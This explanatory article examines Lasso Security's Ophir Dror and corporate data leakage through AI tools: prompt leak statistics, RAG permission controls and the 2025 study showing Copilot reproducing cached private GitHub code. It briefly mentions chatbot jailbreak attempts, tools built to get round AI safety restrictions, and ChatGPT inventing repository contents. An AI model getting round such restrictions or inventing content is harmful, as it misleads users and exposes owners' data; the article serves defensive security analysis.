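# Ophir Dror on how language models leak company data and how to protect it

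## Who Ophir Dror is, and the leak that starts with an employee's prompt

Ophir Dror is co-founder and chief product officer of Lasso Security, an Israeli company that sells software to protect AI systems and the data people put into them. The Org's career profile, *Ophir Dror*, lists him as a former product manager at Segasec, an anti-phishing start-up, and at Mimecast, the email security firm that bought it. He was then head of product at Cybear and chief executive of Vinco, which worked on putting language models into production. Sources disagree about who founded Segasec. CTech's *The Wiz of GenAI security?* names Dror and Elad Schulman, while Halon's *Global email security firm Mimecast acquires Israel's Segasec* names Schulman and Gad Akuka. Dror and Schulman started Lasso in 2023 with two former colleagues. By September 2026 the company had raised more than $37 million, according to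 SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security launches CPU-only AI guardrail, raises $30M* (2026), and its customers included BMW and the US Department of Homeland Security. Because Dror's company sells protection against the leaks he warns about, his claims need checking against people who do not work for Lasso.

These leaks involve large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt. The prompt is the text, with any attached files, that a person or program sends to the model. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chat services built on LLMs. An employee who pastes a contract into one of them and asks for a summary has sent the contract to another company. Schulman, now Lasso's chief executive, told CTech about résumés full of personal details, salary spreadsheets uploaded to make a graph, and sales contracts uploaded for comparison. He considers this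 innocent disclosure a bigger threat than outside attack.

Prompts are only one way company data can leak. A provider may train later models on its users' conversations, and a company may fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on the company's own data. In both cases, the data can end up inside the model. Some chatbots fetch company documents to answer questions, and they can fetch one that the person asking should never see. Anyone who reads a model's output may then see any of this material.

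When chatbots arrived, companies already had data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive data leaving a company, mostly by matching patterns. This works well for payment card numbers, which have a standard length and end in a checksum digit, so a scanner can find one in a long document with few mistakes. Programmers write these patterns as regular expressions, formulas that match strings of characters. But the method is brittle, and Schulman said existing tools do not recognise a card number that somebody types into ChatGPT in words. Davis (2026), who is outside Schulman's company, gives a similar account in *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, a research paper for the training institute SANS. Corporate DLP products use some machine learning, Davis writes, but most of their detection still relies on regular expressions or keywords.

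### The policy tool of May 2024

Lasso's answer was a "custom policy wizard", which it launched on 22 May 2024. A security manager writes a rule in ordinary English, and the software applies it to what employees send to chatbots.

Dror begins his case for the product by distinguishing two kinds of data. Structured data, such as card numbers, identity numbers and email addresses, has a fixed form. He accepts that it still needs protecting, but his newer concern is what he calls knowledge leakage, the leaking of know-how that has no fixed form. His examples in SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security brings contextual data protection to generative AI applications* (2024) are specifications of upcoming features, designers' briefs for future models and the finance department's budgets.

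Dror complained that fixed patterns "fail to catch 'near' or 'similar.'" An employee might, for example, type "We drop the two cheapest models in March and put the money into the trail range." A competitor would pay for that information, but the sentence contains nothing for a regular expression to match. Adding "budget" to a keyword list would block an employee who wanted help formatting a budget spreadsheet, and would still miss the sentence about the models.

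With the wizard, an administrator writes a description instead of a pattern. The journalist Eddy gives Dror's account of the process in *Lasso Security Data Protection Tool Aimed at GenAI Applications*. The administrator types a short sentence, the software expands and validates it, and the administrator can then correct the result. Exceptions handle edge cases. According to SiliconANGLE, administrators can also test a policy against different use cases and adjust it while employees keep working.

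Once live, the policy applies across the organisation through a browser extension and a gateway. The extension covers employees' use of public chatbots. The gateway covers the company's own AI applications, such as a search tool for staff or a support chatbot for customers, and checks both requests and answers. A violation usually blocks the session, so the employee has to write a new prompt, and the administrator gets an alert and an entry to investigate.

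Two examples accompanied the launch. In one, a policy forbids human resources staff from discussing salaries. The software should then block talk of wages, compensation and benefits inside the company, however the employee words it, but allow general and public information about pay. In the other, which Dror gave to Eddy, the head of security at a shoe retailer wants to stop designers from sharing images of the future line or discussing it. Dror said the engine would create and enforce that policy "in a matter of seconds".

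The shoe example is hard because a description of an unreleased shoe reads much like a description of one already in the shops. Telling them apart requires the company's launch calendar, which the prompt does not contain. Software that has only the prompt and a one-sentence rule must either guess or block designers from discussing shoes at all. The salary rule has a milder version of the same problem, since discussing salaries is a large part of human resources work. A buyer would most want to know how often the wizard gets such cases right, but neither Lasso's launch release nor Dror's two interviews contain an error rate for missed leaks or false alarms.

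Dror also exaggerated how much the wizard changes. In its press release, Lasso Security (2024) quoted him as saying that the wizard "marks the end of rule-based policies". But a sentence forbidding talk of salaries is still a rule, even if nobody has to translate it into a formula first. Lasso Security's brochure for the same wizard also shows a policy screen listing credit card numbers, US social security numbers and British and Israeli identity numbers, each with its own setting to block or alert. The new method therefore adds to the old categories rather than replacing them, which is sensible because a simple exact check works for data with an exact form.

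### How often prompts carry sensitive data

Lasso published its main evidence for the size of the problem a year later, in a post signed by "The Lasso Team" rather than Dror. Lasso Security's *Lasso Research Reveals 13% of Generative AI Prompts Contain Sensitive Organizational Data* (2025) covers December 2023 to February 2025. Lasso does not give the number of prompts, users or companies in the sample, or explain how it classified prompts. It also does not state how many flagged prompts its software stopped before they reached a chatbot.

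The 13% also counts more than the headline describes. The body of the post says these prompts carry "security or compliance risks", which include violent, explicit or hateful content. Such content is a problem for an employer but not a leak. The published categories are code and access tokens (4% of prompts), network information such as internal addresses (5%), personal and payment data (1.4%) and unsafe content (0.2%). They add up to 10.6%. Attempts to make a chatbot break its own restrictions add another 0.3%, and Lasso doesn't explain the remaining two or so percentage points.

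Lasso also gives percentages within the categories, which are easy to misread. It found exposed credentials, secrets or proprietary code in 30% of the code category, or 1.2% of all prompts. It judged that 38% of the network category, or 1.9% of all prompts, posed a direct risk. The figure for personal data is ambiguous because Lasso writes that "11.2% of prompts containing personal data were flagged", and the 1.4% could be the share of prompts before or after flagging. Depending on that reading, the serious cases total between 3.3% and 4.5% of all prompts, or less if some prompts fall into two categories. That is about a third of the headline figure, but still a real problem for a large company.

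The tokens, network addresses, email addresses and payment details on the list are mostly structured data, which pattern matching handles best. The study has no category for product plans, budgets or deals, so it offers almost no evidence on knowledge leakage, the problem Dror built the wizard to solve.

Better evidence on that comes from a competitor, Harmonic Security, which was founded in the same year as Lasso and also sells a browser extension that monitors what employees send to AI tools. It has published several counts. Its *New Research* (2025) covers 2024, and SiliconANGLE's *Study finds nearly one in 10 generative AI prompts in business disclose* (2025) narrows the period to the last quarter of that year. Harmonic's *The AI Tightrope* (2025) describes the sample for early 2025, and the news site Zawya reported the rate for that sample. Harmonic's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) covers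 the following quarter, and its *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) covers all of 2025.

| Firm and period | Sample | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, December 2023 to February 2025 | Not published | 13% of prompts |
| Harmonic, 2024 | Tens of thousands of prompts | 8.5% of prompts |
| Harmonic, January to March 2025 | About 176,000 prompts from 8,000 users | 6.7% of prompts |
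| Harmonic, April to June 2025 | 1 million prompts and 20,000 files, over 300 tools | 4.37% of prompts, 22% of files |
| Harmonic, all of 2025 | 22.46 million prompts and files, 665 tools | 2.6% of prompts and files |

Harmonic's rates drop by more than two-thirds from top to bottom, but a good part of the drop comes from a change in what Harmonic counted, so it doesn't show that employees became that much more careful. The 2024 sample came from chat tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. The full-year sample also includes 4.1 million prompts to translation tools and 2.1 million to design tools, which hardly ever contained anything sensitive. Without those, the rate rises from 2.6% to about 3.5%. According to SecurityBrief's *ChatGPT drives bulk of enterprise generative AI data risk* (2026), ChatGPT alone accounted for 43.9% of the prompts and 71.2% of the exposures, which works out to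 an exposure rate of roughly 4.2% for ChatGPT prompts. That is still half the 2024 figure. Some of the remaining gap may be a real improvement, but the mix of customers changed as the sample grew, and the detection method may have changed too.

In the 2024 study, according to Security Boulevard's *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data*, customer data made up more than 45% of the sensitive material, employee data almost 27%, and code under 6%. A year later, code was the largest category, at about 30%. Office habits do not usually change that fast, so it seems more likely that the studies covered different customers or used different labels.

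The 2025 data support Dror's central point. Legal discussion, mergers and acquisitions, financial projections and investment portfolios together account for about 48% of the exposures Harmonic Security detected. Access credentials, which are the easiest to catch with a pattern, account for 1%. So a firm that looks for unstructured knowledge in prompts finds a great deal of it, and Dror was right in 2024 that a scanner for card numbers would miss most of it.

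None of these rates describes companies in general. Harmonic Security acknowledges that its data come from organisations that have already bought its protection and may be more careful than most, and that its extension records nothing from mobile apps or from programs that call a model directly. Both firms also decide what counts as sensitive and sell the remedy, so a broad definition does not hurt them. The figure in ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* is a share of people, not prompts, so it includes anyone who does this in even one prompt out of a thousand. A fair reading of the larger samples is that roughly 3% to 5% of prompts to general chatbots contain sensitive data. Lasso's 13% is too poorly documented to change that estimate.

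### Whether data that leaves is gone forever

Dror told Eddy why leaks matter: "Once organizational data leaves the organization, it is gone forever." He added that a company has no "right to be forgotten" and no idea where the data will end up. He groups together four events that differ greatly in likelihood: the data reaches the provider, the provider stores it, the provider trains a model on it, and the model repeats it to a stranger.

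Dror is right about the first, because nobody can unsend a prompt. Harmonic Security's *All Organizations Now Have Employees Using China-Based AI Tools* likewise finds that a company whose data has gone to a Chinese AI service has "no practical way to get it back".

Stored conversations are less permanent, since users can delete them and business customers can negotiate how long a provider keeps them, though customers have to trust the provider to carry out the deletion. Dror's legal aside also needs qualifying, because the European right to erasure belongs to individuals and covers their personal data. A shoe company therefore cannot use it to have a design deleted, but a customer can use it if an employee pasted their details into a chatbot.

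The best-documented harm has also come from stored conversations. Lasso Security's *LLM Data Privacy* (2025), another post by the Lasso team without Dror's name, describes two cases from early 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek left a database open to the internet with more than a million log entries, including chat histories and access keys. A hacker took 34 million lines of chat messages from OmniGPT, a service that gives access to several models. Both were ordinary failures to secure a database. They didn't depend on a model learning anything, so they would have exposed a prompt the day after an employee sent it.

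Whether a provider trains on a prompt depends mainly on the account. Harmonic Security explains that business agreements commonly include an assurance that the provider won't train on customer data, while many free services state that they do. Some providers train on prompts unless the user opts out. Michael Marriott of Harmonic told SC Media that enterprise accounts also often give security teams a log of usage, whereas with personal accounts "they are flying blind".

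The split between account types is therefore more informative than the overall rate. Harmonic Security traced 98,034 of its 579,113 exposures in 2025, or 16.9%, to personal accounts. It could identify the account type at only five providers, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, most of the sensitive prompts in its data went through employer-provided tools. For those prompts, "gone forever" means that a vendor holds a copy under contract, as with company email.

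People most fear the last event, in which a model repeats the data to a stranger, but there is little evidence for it. The model would have to memorise the data. Models learn by adjusting their internal numbers to predict text, and they sometimes fit a passage so closely that they can reproduce it word for word. This is most likely with passages that occur many times in the training data. A budget that one employee pasted once is unlikely to leak this way, because the provider would have to include that conversation in its training data, the model would have to memorise it, and an outsider would have to write a prompt that makes the model reproduce the budget and then recognise it as genuine.

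Security Boulevard's *Massive Amounts of Sensitive Data Being Shared with GenAI Tools* (2026) nonetheless says much of the data will probably turn up in a model's output one day, but cites no case. People usually mention Samsung, whose employees uploaded confidential code to ChatGPT. In Schulman's account to CTech, the company feared a leak of intellectual property and banned outside tools, and nobody retrieved the code from the model. The Lasso team offers another example, nearly 12,000 working passwords and access keys that researchers found in a dataset for training models. But these came from public web pages, where anyone could have copied them before a model was involved, and the researchers did not find them in a chatbot's answers.

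Fine-tuning makes memorisation more likely because the dataset is small, consists of the company's own records, and is often used several times during training. Dror has said little about this under his own name, but the Lasso team recommends treating the fine-tuning data "like a regulated asset" and sketches how a hypothetical large manufacturer might do it. The manufacturer would add noise to sensitive fields using a method called differential privacy, train the model inside hardware that keeps the data encrypted, and then attack the finished model to see whether it reproduces any record. The team reports no results and concedes that such privacy measures can make a model slower and less effective.

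Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the outcome. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. This suits a patient or a customer who appears in one record, but it is less suited to Dror's kind of data. A product plan may run through fifty documents, and for fifty records together the limit loosens to e^(50ε), which is very weak unless ε is tiny. Encrypted hardware keeps outsiders away from the data during training but doesn't affect what the model produces later. The attack test can find a leak but cannot prove that there is none. If a company fine-tunes a model on salary files and then opens it to all its staff, any of them can try to extract the salaries.

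## Company documents that a chatbot shows to the wrong employee

A chatbot can reveal a salary file even if nobody trained a model on it. Many office chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The documents stay outside the model, so the company can correct or delete them. *Riding the RAG Trail* (Dror and Lanyado, 2024) explained how such a system ends up showing documents to the wrong employee, and used the problem to introduce a new Lasso product.

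### How the search picks a document

A RAG system splits the company's documents into short passages. It turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the vectors in a database. When someone asks a question, the system turns the question into a vector too and looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to it. It then sends those passages to the model with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer.

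A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

q is the question and d is a passage. To get q · d, the system multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

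Real vectors can have a thousand or more numbers, and nobody can tell what each one stands for. In this invented example, each vector has three numbers, which stand for pay, the design team and office procedure. A designer preparing for a pay review asks "How much do senior designers earn?", which becomes the vector (4, 3, 0). The database holds three passages.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity | Who may read it |
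|---|---|---|---|
| Design team salary file | (12, 5, 0) | 0.97 | Human resources |
| Guide to pay reviews | (4, 0, 3) | 0.64 | All staff |
| Design team directory | (0, 4, 3) | 0.48 | All staff |

For the salary file, q · d is 4 × 12 + 3 × 5 = 63, the lengths are 5 and 13, and 63/65 is 0.97. If the system sends the two best passages to the model, the designer gets a list of colleagues' salaries without tricking the system. The salary file comes first because it answers the question best, and the formula doesn't depend on who is asking.

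Now suppose the system first checks which files the designer may read, then searches only those. It leaves out the salary file, so the guide (0.64) and the directory (0.48) go to the model. The chatbot can explain how pay reviews work, but it cannot give anybody's salary because the model never received any salary data.

Maheshwar (2026) demonstrated this with working code in *RAG with Access Control*. Maheshwar works for AuthZed, which sells permission software. A user called Kim asked about paid holidays, and the chatbot took the answer, 50 days, from a document Kim had permission to read. After Maheshwar withdrew that permission, the chatbot replied that its documents did not specify any paid holidays.

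The system can also search first and then remove any documents the user isn't allowed to read. In the designer's case, that would leave only the guide, because the salary file had taken one of the two places in the results. Both methods keep the forbidden text from the model, but filtering after the search can leave the model with too little information to answer the question.

### The two usual remedies

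Dror and Lanyado write that RAG "does not natively support access control" and that most vector databases make it hard to add. They describe two ways to add access control.

A company can run separate databases, such as one for finance, one for human resources and a general one for everybody, and send each question to the database that fits the employee's role. Dror and Lanyado warn that this makes the system more complex and uses more computing power. The same document may end up in several databases in versions that no longer match, and it is awkward to serve an employee who needs both finance and personnel data.

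The other way is to keep one database and label each document with the roles or people allowed to read it, as in the designer's example. Dror and Lanyado object that filtering can slow searches of large collections, detailed permissions are easy to set up wrongly, and somebody has to update the labels whenever people change jobs.

They give no figures for these drawbacks, but the drawbacks are plausible. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also finds that access and privacy controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality somewhat.

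Germany's data protection authorities jointly advise companies that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to separate data by department or purpose and to set access rights on the source documents and on areas of the vector database (DSK, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*, 2025). Companies need these controls outside the language model because they can't set each user's access to information inside it. Employees should also have the right role before they ask the chatbot anything.

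OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, part of a widely used list of security risks in LLM applications, also calls for databases that enforce access permissions and for strict partitions between groups of users. The list's 2026 edition still includes these weaknesses, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

### Files that are open to everyone

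Both remedies depend on correct permissions. Dror and Lanyado point out that many shared drives contain files marked open to "Everyone". Such a file can sit deep in a folder for years without causing trouble, because hardly anyone knows it is there. A RAG system searches by meaning, so an employee who has never heard of the file can get its contents by asking a question. If the designer's salary file had been marked open to "Everyone", the permission filter would have let it through.

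This is the strongest part of the article, and it is supported by Microsoft's guidance for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's files and emails. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot and warns that the assistant may use broadly shared files "that the user is unaware of". The causes are mundane. Microsoft's examples include sharing links that default to everyone and folders whose permissions no longer match those of the site that holds them. Schafer (2026), in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, adds access granted for a project and not withdrawn when it ended.

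*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Copilot could let customers read personnel documents and their chief executives' emails. That report appeared in November 2024, three months after Dror and Lanyado's article. The problem was still current in December 2026, when *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reported that security experts thought Copilot respects permissions but that those permissions allow too much.

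Many companies do not fully review permissions before they deploy AI tools. Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers in the United States and Britain. Schafer reports that 76% said their organisations had deployed or piloted AI tools with access to Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions beforehand. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) gives the 43% as a share of organisations that already had AI agents in Microsoft 365, which is a little more worrying because the agents were already in place.

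*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey by another vendor, CoreView, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. Both vendors benefit from that fear, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

### Context-based access control

Lasso addresses this problem with what it calls context-based access control (CBAC), which decides whether a particular person should ask a particular question and receive the answer. CBAC is mainly meant to stop employees from getting sensitive information even when their permissions allow it.

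Companies usually grant access by role, such as editor or administrator, or by attributes, such as department, location and security clearance. Dror told VentureBeat that both methods fail because they look at "something very static" that is inherited from elsewhere and that nobody manages. The over-shared files support his complaint about management. "Static" fits attributes less well, because rules based on them can depend on the user's situation at the moment of the request, according to Axiomatics, which sells attribute-based software.

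CBAC evaluates the person's identity and role, whether they should be asking the question, and whether they should get this answer from the data connected to the model. According to VentureBeat, it does this with supervised machine learning, trained on examples of users' past behaviour. Dror said the product also uses "many different heuristics" to tell an anomaly from a legitimate request. It can take roles from Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of staff accounts, or run without it.

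Learning from past behaviour is less reliable for a new employee, who has no history, and for somebody who has just moved from design to finance, whose history reflects the old job. Past behaviour may also include years of people opening files they should not have been able to open, which the software could learn to treat as normal. Dror did not explain how CBAC handles these problems.

For the launch, Lasso Security demonstrated a policy written in ordinary English. The software blocked a finance employee who asked about another department's information and allowed a research and development employee who asked the same questions. But an ordinary department filter would have produced the same result. A more useful demonstration would have used an over-shared file and an employee who had permission to open it.

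Lasso's launch release, the article and the VentureBeat interview contain no error rates or outside tests. In a fact sheet from March 2026, Lasso Security advertises "99.8% accuracy" for its detections in general, without naming CBAC or giving a method or dataset. Accuracy is also of little use to a buyer when violations are rare. If two questions in a thousand are improper, software that allows every question is 99.8% accurate without blocking either one.

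### Learned judgement or a fixed check

Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, make the best case against relying on a product like CBAC. They argue that only a deterministic check, one that always gives the same result for the same permissions, can reliably prevent these leaks. A filter that judges text can be wrong, either showing an employee a forbidden document or blocking one they need to do their job. Filtering the answer is also too late, because the model has already read the document and may paraphrase it in a way the filter misses. A correct permission check before retrieval avoids these problems because the model never receives text the employee isn't allowed to see.

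They would make the check stricter than most systems do. If an assistant drafts Alice's reply to Bob, it should use only documents that both of them may read, unless Alice agrees to share more. Microsoft also has a commercial interest here because it sells products built on permissions, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

Experiments support the worry about errors. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that uses a language model to judge whether a question and its answer suit the user's role. Real company data is hard to get, so the researchers tested the filter on the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, with 603 spell descriptions as the documents and character classes as the job roles. A wizard, for example, may ask about Fireball but not about Cure Wounds. The best version judged 85% of 389 questions correctly, compared with 91% for a simple filter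 that matched the role to tags on each spell.

The kinds of error matter more than the totals. The precision and recall that Lorenzo and colleagues report imply that the language-model filter let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions and wrongly blocked about 35 of the 128 permitted ones, while the tag filter let through about 5 and wrongly blocked about 32. Some of the tag filter's failures happened because the search missed the right document, and others because the model answered from its own knowledge of the game. Failures from the model's own knowledge should be rarer in a company, because a model normally hasn't seen the company's salary file in training.

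In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested whether models could apply written permissions to questions about databases. In their two-step design, one model wrote the database query and another checked it against the user's permissions. On the harder of two datasets, GPT-4o-mini allowed about 5% of the requests it should have refused, and more than a fifth of its refusals were wrong. Longer and more complex policies made every system less reliable. Klisura and colleagues got the correct answers from an ordinary program that compared each request with the permissions, so a company does not need a model to apply rules that precise.

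Both experiments used small or older models. Current ones would probably do better, though subtle cases may remain hard. The classifiers in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) rejected nearly all obvious outsiders but only about 70% of subtler mismatches. An over-shared file mostly produces subtle cases, since the person asking is a real employee with a plausible reason.

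However, these experiments also assume that permissions are correct, while CBAC is meant for cases where they are wrong. In *ARBITER* the tags were correct by design, and no spell was labeled "Everyone". A deterministic check enforces wrong permissions as reliably as correct ones. Bhatt and colleagues concede in their conclusion that permission lists can be wrong and that companies must find and fix the mistakes.

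Documents that mix permitted and forbidden material are also hard to label. A project report may contain a schedule that the whole team needs and a page on planned redundancies. A single label on the report either hides the schedule or exposes the redundancies. The German authorities suggest splitting documents where necessary, and a RAG system already cuts them into passages that could carry their own labels. But somebody has to decide on thousands of labels, and pattern matching helps little where the risk is knowledge leakage. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a research review, concludes that checking identity before retrieval is no longer enough. It describes a move towards finer controls that take account of context and recheck permissions before text reaches the model.

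Dror and Lanyado recommend putting CBAC on top of separate databases or document permissions, which is a reasonable place for it. There, a mistake by CBAC can expose only what the permissions already allowed. But the company still has to maintain those permissions, so Dror and Lanyado are wrong to promise RAG "without the overhead" of the older methods. Dror also told VentureBeat that CBAC can work as a standalone product. If a company used it that way, with no permission check underneath, every leak it missed would reach the employee.

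## The 2025 study of private GitHub code reachable through Microsoft Copilot

A chatbot that searches the web works much like the RAG systems above, and it can show people material that the owner has since removed from public view. In February 2025 Lasso announced that Microsoft Copilot could reproduce code from GitHub repositories that their owners had made private or deleted. This Copilot is Microsoft's public chatbot, not Microsoft 365 Copilot. The announcement quotes Dror and Bar Lanyado, Dror's co-author on the RAG article.

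GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and a record of the changes to them. The owner can switch a repository between public and private.

### From a LinkedIn post to Lasso's own code

Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) begins with an August 2024 LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories and exposing their data. When Lasso's researchers looked up the repository in question, GitHub returned a "page not found" error, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still listed its pages, so the repository had once been public.

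Bing uses a program to visit web pages and add them to an index. According to Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, an algorithm determines which pages the program visits and how often. Bing also kept a cache, which stored copies of pages as they were when the program visited, and searchers could open a copy from a link beside the result. When an owner makes a repository private, GitHub blocks public access at once, but an old copy can stay in Bing's cache.

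ChatGPT, which used Bing for its searches, did not have the contents. Each time the researchers asked for them, ChatGPT replied that it had no direct access and made up plausible content from the repository's name. These replies did not support the claim about training.

The researchers then searched Bing for Lasso's own repositories and found one that the company had briefly made public by mistake. ChatGPT sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but gave none of its contents. Copilot returned real data from when it was public. Dror said in TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) that "anyone in the world could ask Copilot the right question" and get this data. Lasso calls it zombie data, meaning data that people can still retrieve even though its owner believes it is private or deleted.

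Lasso writes that Copilot was "seemingly" retrieving a cached copy, which is the most likely explanation. Microsoft lists OpenAI's GPT among the models behind Bing's AI features, and ChatGPT also runs on GPT models. If those models had memorised the code in training, ChatGPT might have produced some of it too. It is more likely that the two chatbots differed in what they could fetch.

Some accounts of the study got the cause wrong. A podcast summary from the SANS Internet Storm Center attributed the exposure to the training of GitHub Copilot, a separate tool that suggests code to programmers. The AI-generated notes in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Exposes Private GitHub Data* repeat the mistake in several places. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because deleting a page from a search company's cache is much easier than removing a document from a trained model.

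### What the numbers count

Lasso next tried to find out how many other repositories had left copies behind. The researchers used a public archive of GitHub activity to list organisations' repositories that had been public at some time in 2024. They checked which of these had vanished from GitHub, searched Bing for cached pages from the missing ones, and scanned those pages for secrets.

The researchers recovered pages from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, IBM and PayPal. The pages contained more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets for services such as OpenAI and Google's cloud. They also contained the names of more than 100 internal software packages that could be open to dependency confusion. In that attack, an outsider publishes a malicious package under the name of an internal one, and the company's software installs the malicious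 one by mistake.

All of these are counts of what Bing's cache held. TechCrunch went further and reported that more than 20,000 repositories "still had data accessible through Copilot", as did TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*. But Lasso's post shows Copilot returning content from only two repositories, Lasso's own and one from a later test. Copilot could probably reach many of the others, since it drew on Bing, but Lasso did not publish a test of each one.

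The repositories counted as "private" may also include deleted ones, since a page goes missing whether the owner hides the repository or deletes it. Lasso did not separate repositories that companies published by accident from those they published on purpose and later retired. One of its examples is a Microsoft repository named "responsible-ai-hub", which sounds like something Microsoft meant people to read. The 16,290 organisations need not all be companies, because a GitHub organisation is a shared account that anyone can open.

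In its press release, Lasso (2025) wrote that the flaw had exposed "entire confidential archives". The method doesn't establish that, because the researchers collected whatever pages Bing had, which may have been only a few from each repository. Even if every secret came from a different repository, only about 1.5% of the repositories yielded one. Lasso also reported that some credentials gave access to company systems, which is serious, but it didn't say how many.

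Lasso's accounts also differ on whom it warned. In its post and press release, Lasso claimed that it contacted every affected organisation, but Dror told TechCrunch that it contacted those that were "severely affected", which is more plausible given that the list had 16,290 names. Lasso had named Amazon Web Services among the affected companies before publication. Amazon denied it, and Lasso removed the references on legal advice but stood by its research.

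### Microsoft's partial fix

Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated it "low severity" and called the caching acceptable. That view is defensible, since every page had once been public. But an owner who had accidentally exposed code, corrected the mistake, and then saw GitHub's error page had no reason to suspect Copilot could still produce the code.

Sources disagree about when Microsoft acted. According to TechCrunch, Microsoft removed the cache links in December 2024. Lasso's press release and Calcalist's *Microsoft Copilot flaw exposes thousands of private GitHub repositories* say it restricted public access to the cache in January 2025. Bing's team announced on 11 December that it had removed the links that week, according to Neowin's *Microsoft follows Google's footsteps, removes cache links from Bing search results* (2024). Lasso's post says the links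 disappeared, and the address that held the cached pages stopped working, within two weeks of Lasso's report to Microsoft. That fits the December date if Lasso wrote to Microsoft at the end of November. The January date may refer to a later step or be an error.

It is also doubtful that Lasso's report caused the change. Microsoft was testing the removal of cache links well before Lasso began its research, as it confirmed in Search Engine Land's *Bing Search tests removing cache link*, published a couple of months after Google dropped its own cache links in February 2024. Schwartz (2024), in *Bing officially removes cache link from search results*, also describes many months of testing. The Bing team said it removed the link because many pages were not suited to cache viewing, and did not mention security.

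Removing the links did not delete the copies. In its announcement, the Bing team told site owners where they could still see the content Bing had collected from their pages. On 14 January 2025, Lasso's researchers read that Microsoft was taking legal action against a group accused of building tools to get round the safety restrictions on its AI services. The repository for one tool was no longer on GitHub, but Copilot still gave the researchers code from it. Microsoft's change had stopped people from opening the cached pages themselves, but Copilot could still read at least some of them, so Calcalist was wrong to write that the change had effectively dealt with further exposure.

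The test covered only one repository, and Microsoft did not answer TechCrunch's questions, so nobody outside Microsoft knows how many of the 20,580 repositories Copilot could still reach. The test also can't show how Copilot behaves in late 2026.

Microsoft has since given websites more control. In *Bing Introduces Support for the data-nosnippet HTML Attribute*, Madhavan, Canel and Milos describe a tag that keeps chosen parts of a page out of search previews and AI answers. Microsoft rewrote its guidelines for website owners in February 2026, and the new introduction, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)*, covers Copilot as well as search. According to Search Engine Journal, one tag now keeps a page's content out of Copilot's answers, and another limits Copilot to the address, title and a short extract.

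These tags would have done little for Lasso, because a website's operator sets them, and GitHub's pages are run by GitHub, not the repository's owner. The tags also have to be in place before a leak. An owner who discovers a leak afterwards can use a Bing form to request the removal of an outdated copy, but must know that the copy exists.

### Replacing the key

Lasso advised the affected organisations to revoke (cancel) any compromised keys, or rotate (cancel and replace) those that programs still needed. A key works for anyone who has it until the service stops accepting it, so hiding the repository leaves copies in Bing's cache or on an attacker's computer usable. Cancelling the key disables every copy, including those the owner doesn't know about.

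Many companies never do it. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022 and reported in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The share was 66% for secrets from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. Owners had dealt with almost a quarter of the 2025 leaks but only about 36% of the 2022 ones, so a key that isn't replaced early will probably keep working for years. GitGuardian says teams leave keys in place because they fear that changing them will break running systems.

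Truffle Security, another vendor in this market, scanned a snapshot of 224 million public repositories assembled to train AI models. Its *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that 543,699 credentials from the snapshot still worked in July 2026. Half had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. Truffle Security counted only credentials that still worked, so 784 days is not the lifetime of a typical leaked key. Still, the 300 or so keys in Bing's cache are a small part of the problem compared with the half a million working keys that anyone can read on GitHub itself.

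Since February 2024, GitHub has by default blocked uploads to public repositories when it recognises a secret in them, though the programmer can override the block. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate of leaks for the types of secret it covers. But almost 200,000 of the working credentials appeared after the change, and 51.8% of the total were of types that the default settings don't block.

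A Google Maps key is meant to appear in a web page, while a key for Google's Gemini AI service can run up charges for its owner. Both begin with the same characters, so a scanner that checks only the pattern can't distinguish them. Dror's complaint about pattern matching therefore applies to some structured data too.

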